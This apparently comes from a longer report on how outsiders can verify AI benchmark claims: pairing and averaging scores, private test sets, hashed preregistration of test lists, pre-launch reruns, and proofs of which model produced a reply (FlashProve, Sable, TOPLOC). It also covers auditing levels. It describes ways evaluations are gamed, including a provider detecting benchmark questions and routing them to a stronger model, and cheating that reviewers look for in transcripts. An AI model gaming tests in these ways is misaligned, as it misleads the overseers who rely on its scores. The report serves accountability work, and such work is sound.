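Pairing alone often isn't enough to confirm a small gain. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of real models and found that the paired error is usually about as large as the error on one model's score. Here that would be 1.8 points, so a 3-point gain could still be luck. Averaging several attempts at each task reduces the error further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the smallest gap Wang could reliably detect fell from 11 points with unpaired scores to 8 with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 with pairing and averaging.

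A list of passes and failures by task number doesn't contain the questions, so secrecy is a poor reason to withhold it. Full transcripts are more sensitive because they contain the questions and sometimes reasoning that a rival could train on. But they let readers regrade the answers and look for cheating, as METR's reviewers did with GPT-5.4. Neither kind of record proves that the results are genuine or that they come from the developer's first run rather than its best.

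### Held-out sets

If the benchmark's owner keeps the questions secret and runs the test itself, a developer can't simply train on them. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, give an example of why this matters: GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from a programming contest site but none of ten recent ones.

Secrecy also makes a bad test harder to spot. FutureHouse could challenge answers in Humanity's Last Exam because it could read the questions. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a benchmark's questions, answers and scoring thresholds private, but publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, the American college admissions test, works roughly this way. Its owner keeps the questions private but publishes studies of how well scores predict college grades. Few AI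 benchmarks are documented nearly as well. In the database behind Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for.

The test's owner could go further and let an outside expert inspect a random sample of questions in confidence. If the expert checks 60 and finds no faults, readers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the whole set are faulty.

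Questions are harder to keep secret from an AI developer than from a student, because testing a model on the developer's servers requires the test's owner to send every question there, and the developer could store them. Truong and colleagues suggest replacing questions regularly or limiting how often a model is tested on them. Replacing questions can break the long series of scores that forecasters need, unless the owner keeps some old questions to link each edition to the next.

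Readers also have to trust the test's owner. The American standards institute NIST tests face-recognition software on images that vendors never see, and it has no commercial stake in the results. Scale AI runs private leaderboards for language models but also sells training data to developers, and Truong and colleagues warn that this data could resemble its test questions. A test set may also be withheld from some developers but not others, as with FrontierMath, most of which OpenAI had.

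### Registering tests in advance

A developer can commit to a list of tests without revealing it, using a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer writes a file that lists every test it will run on a model, with the conditions.
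2. It adds a long random string to the file.
3. It computes the file's hash and publishes it somewhere that an outside party dates, such as a public registry.
4. It runs the tests.
5. It publishes the original file and the results. Anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

The random string stops people from guessing the list. If the file contained only names chosen from 20 well-known benchmarks, there would be about a million possible lists, and a rival could hash them all in seconds.

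After this, the developer can't hide a poor result by quietly dropping a test or changing its conditions.

Researchers already use parts of this procedure. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked each evaluation plan with a SHA-256 hash that readers can recompute. The date a plan was frozen also needs outside confirmation. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) also hashed its plan, but acknowledges that only the researchers' private repository records when they froze it, so readers can check that their copy is unchanged but must trust the researchers about the date.

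Registering a plan before the model exists is stronger still. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) put its protocol on a public registry on March 25, 2026, and applied it to six models released later, so the researchers couldn't have picked settings to suit those models. Registration by a developer is weaker evidence, because the developer can test unfinished versions of its model throughout training and then list the benchmarks that look promising.

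A developer could also register ten lists and open only the most flattering one. A public log with one numbered list per model would prevent this, since everyone could see any entry the developer never opened. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a similar rule for audits of AI research agents. Every audit that starts would count against a fixed allowance for false positives, even if nobody finishes it. Without such a rule, an agent that should fail but has a 5% chance of passing each audit by luck would pass at least one of five audits about 23% of the time.

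Registration can't reveal a test that the developer ran but never listed. An employee might report it, or an inspector might find it in the company's computing logs.

A company that publishes a redacted report could also publish a hash of the full version on the same day. If a regulator or parliamentary committee received the full version a year later, it could use the hash to confirm that the company hadn't edited it since.

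### Independent reruns before launch

A developer can give an outside tester its model a week or so before launch and let the tester publish the scores on launch day. The tester can test the model with a shared harness and with the developer's own, and report both results. METR and Apollo Research already do some safety testing before release, but reruns of ordinary benchmarks, such as Epoch AI's, usually come after most people have seen the developer's figures.

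A rerun confirms that someone else can get the score, but not that customers will receive the same model. OpenAI's o3 changed between its announcement and its release, and Meta's entry on Arena was never the version people could download. The tester can repeat some of the tasks on the public model, which should reveal a large change. A small change would be hard to distinguish from random variation, and a dishonest provider could recognise the benchmark's questions and send them to a stronger model.

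### Proving which model answered

In *TOPLOC* (2025), Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues propose a check that needs fairly little computing power. The provider records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity as it answers, and a checker who has the model can test whether the fingerprint matches. This works for open models, but a developer that keeps its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) secret won't give them to every checker.

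Special hardware avoids that problem. Anthropic has researched servers that can prove they are trustworthy before they process encrypted data. It developed the idea to protect users' data and its own models, but the same kind of proof could show which model a server has loaded. The checker would then have to trust that the hardware is secure.

A cryptographic proof requires neither the weights nor special hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype the company released in November with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The provider first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them, and can then prove that a given reply came from those weights. If the developer uses the same commitment during the pre-launch test and after release, outsiders can check that the weights haven't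 changed.

Proofs are expensive, so a tester would probably ask for only a few. The tester should choose which replies to check after receiving them, so that the provider can't prepare. If the provider secretly uses another model for a share *s* of its replies, the chance of catching at least one substitution in *k* random checks is

$$1 - (1-s)^k$$

With 10% of replies substituted, 30 checks would catch the provider about 96% of the time.

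*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports FlashProve's resource use on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Committing to the weights, which is done once, took about 39 minutes. A proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check. Producing proofs needed roughly 72 times as much GPU capacity as running the model normally. Pogorelec adds that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the code all match.

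FlashProve isn't ready to certify a benchmark run. Solberg (2026), who presents a rival system in *Sable*, points out that each FlashProve proof checks only one token by default. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. FlashProve doesn't check the random sampling that models normally use to choose the next word, and an agent's work on a coding task can run far beyond 1,024 tokens. FlashProve also has to convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. The converted model's top choice for the next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A developer would therefore have to serve the converted version, or the proof would cover a slightly different model from the one it serves.

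Sable covers whole replies, including the random choices, and has handled texts of 16,384 tokens. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6 cents. But each proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

Even a perfect proof about the weights wouldn't show which product the tester had used, because the same weights can score very differently with another harness or reasoning setting. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to cover hidden instructions and reasoning budgets as well, without changing how a company normally runs its models. One of its proofs took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so the method is probably far from practical for leading models.

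### Letting someone else read the evidence

Rerunning a test can't settle a claim like METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, because the evidence is internal data and interviews. A second evaluator or a regulator would have to read that evidence unredacted. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence such a review deserves.

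| Level | What the auditors do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company, and mainly assess particular systems | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Take still less for granted, until at AAL-4 they can rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

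METR's employee-like access at Anthropic probably comes close to AAL-2 in depth, but each of its reviews covers only part of the company's risks. Brundage and colleagues include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits. Labelling each review with a level is still a good idea, because "independently assessed" can describe anything from a week with a questionnaire to months inside the company.

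A second evaluator could change a forecast a lot. In the earlier example, one assessment raised a forecaster's probability of an AI-driven pace of at least 1.7 from 4% to 20%. A second, fully independent assessment of the same strength would raise it to 60%. Two evaluators who read the same files aren't fully independent, so the real increase would be smaller, though less so if each recorded an estimate before seeing the other's.

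The public would still see only the readers' conclusions. The readers might also all miss the same problem, or never learn about evidence that the company didn't collect.

### Crash tests and financial audits

Carmakers first complained that Euro NCAP's crash tests were too severe for any car to earn top marks, but a Volvo earned them within five months. Euro NCAP has since changed its tests repeatedly, and it labels ratings from different eras as not comparable. AI benchmark developers could easily do the same.

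The comparison between car crash tests and AI benchmarks fails in two ways. A car stays the same after Euro NCAP buys it, but a developer can change a hosted model overnight. Euro NCAP can also publish its test in advance because designing a car to do well in it usually makes the car safer, whereas training a model on a benchmark's questions may do little except raise its score.

Like METR at Anthropic, financial auditors read confidential records and publish an opinion. But evaluators have no shared rules for measuring how much of a speed-up is due to AI, whereas accountants have them for measuring revenue. A financial auditor can also ask a bank to confirm a company's balance, while much of the evidence about an unreleased model exists only inside the developer. Accounts cover a finished year, but a conclusion about an AI system can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore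 want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding. They also propose a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors in 2002 after a series of corporate scandals.

### The smallest useful package

A forecaster who wants to check a single claimed gain needs much less than a full audit. Suppose an invented developer releases Heron 5 and announces that it scores 84% on a coding benchmark of 500 tasks, up from 78% for Heron 4. Four items would be enough:

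| Item | What the developer or owner publishes | What the forecaster can check |
|---|---|---|
| Test conditions | The exact version of each model, and the same harness, token limit and single attempt per task for both | Whether the scores are comparable |
| Results by task number | Both models solve 375 tasks, only Heron 5 solves 45, only Heron 4 solves 15, and neither solves 65 | How precise the gain is |
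| Registered list of tests | Twelve tests, hashed three weeks before launch and opened on launch day with every score | Whether the developer chose a flattering benchmark |
| Rerun by the benchmark's owner | Results for both models on all 500 tasks, using the public versions | Whether the gain is real and applies to the product |

The forecaster calculates a gain of 6 points from the task results, with a 95% interval of 3 to 9. The owner reruns the test and measures a gain of 5.4 points, which is close enough to confirm the claim. But the average gain across the twelve registered tests is only 2 points. The forecaster should therefore use the coding gain in a coding forecast, but not treat it as typical of Heron 5's overall progress.

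If each attempt costs $2, the owner's rerun costs about $2,000. The developer reveals no training methods or weights, and the owner publishes no questions. The package wouldn't work for a model that only the developer's staff can use. For that model, someone with inside access would have to run the benchmark or compare the published results with the company's logs.
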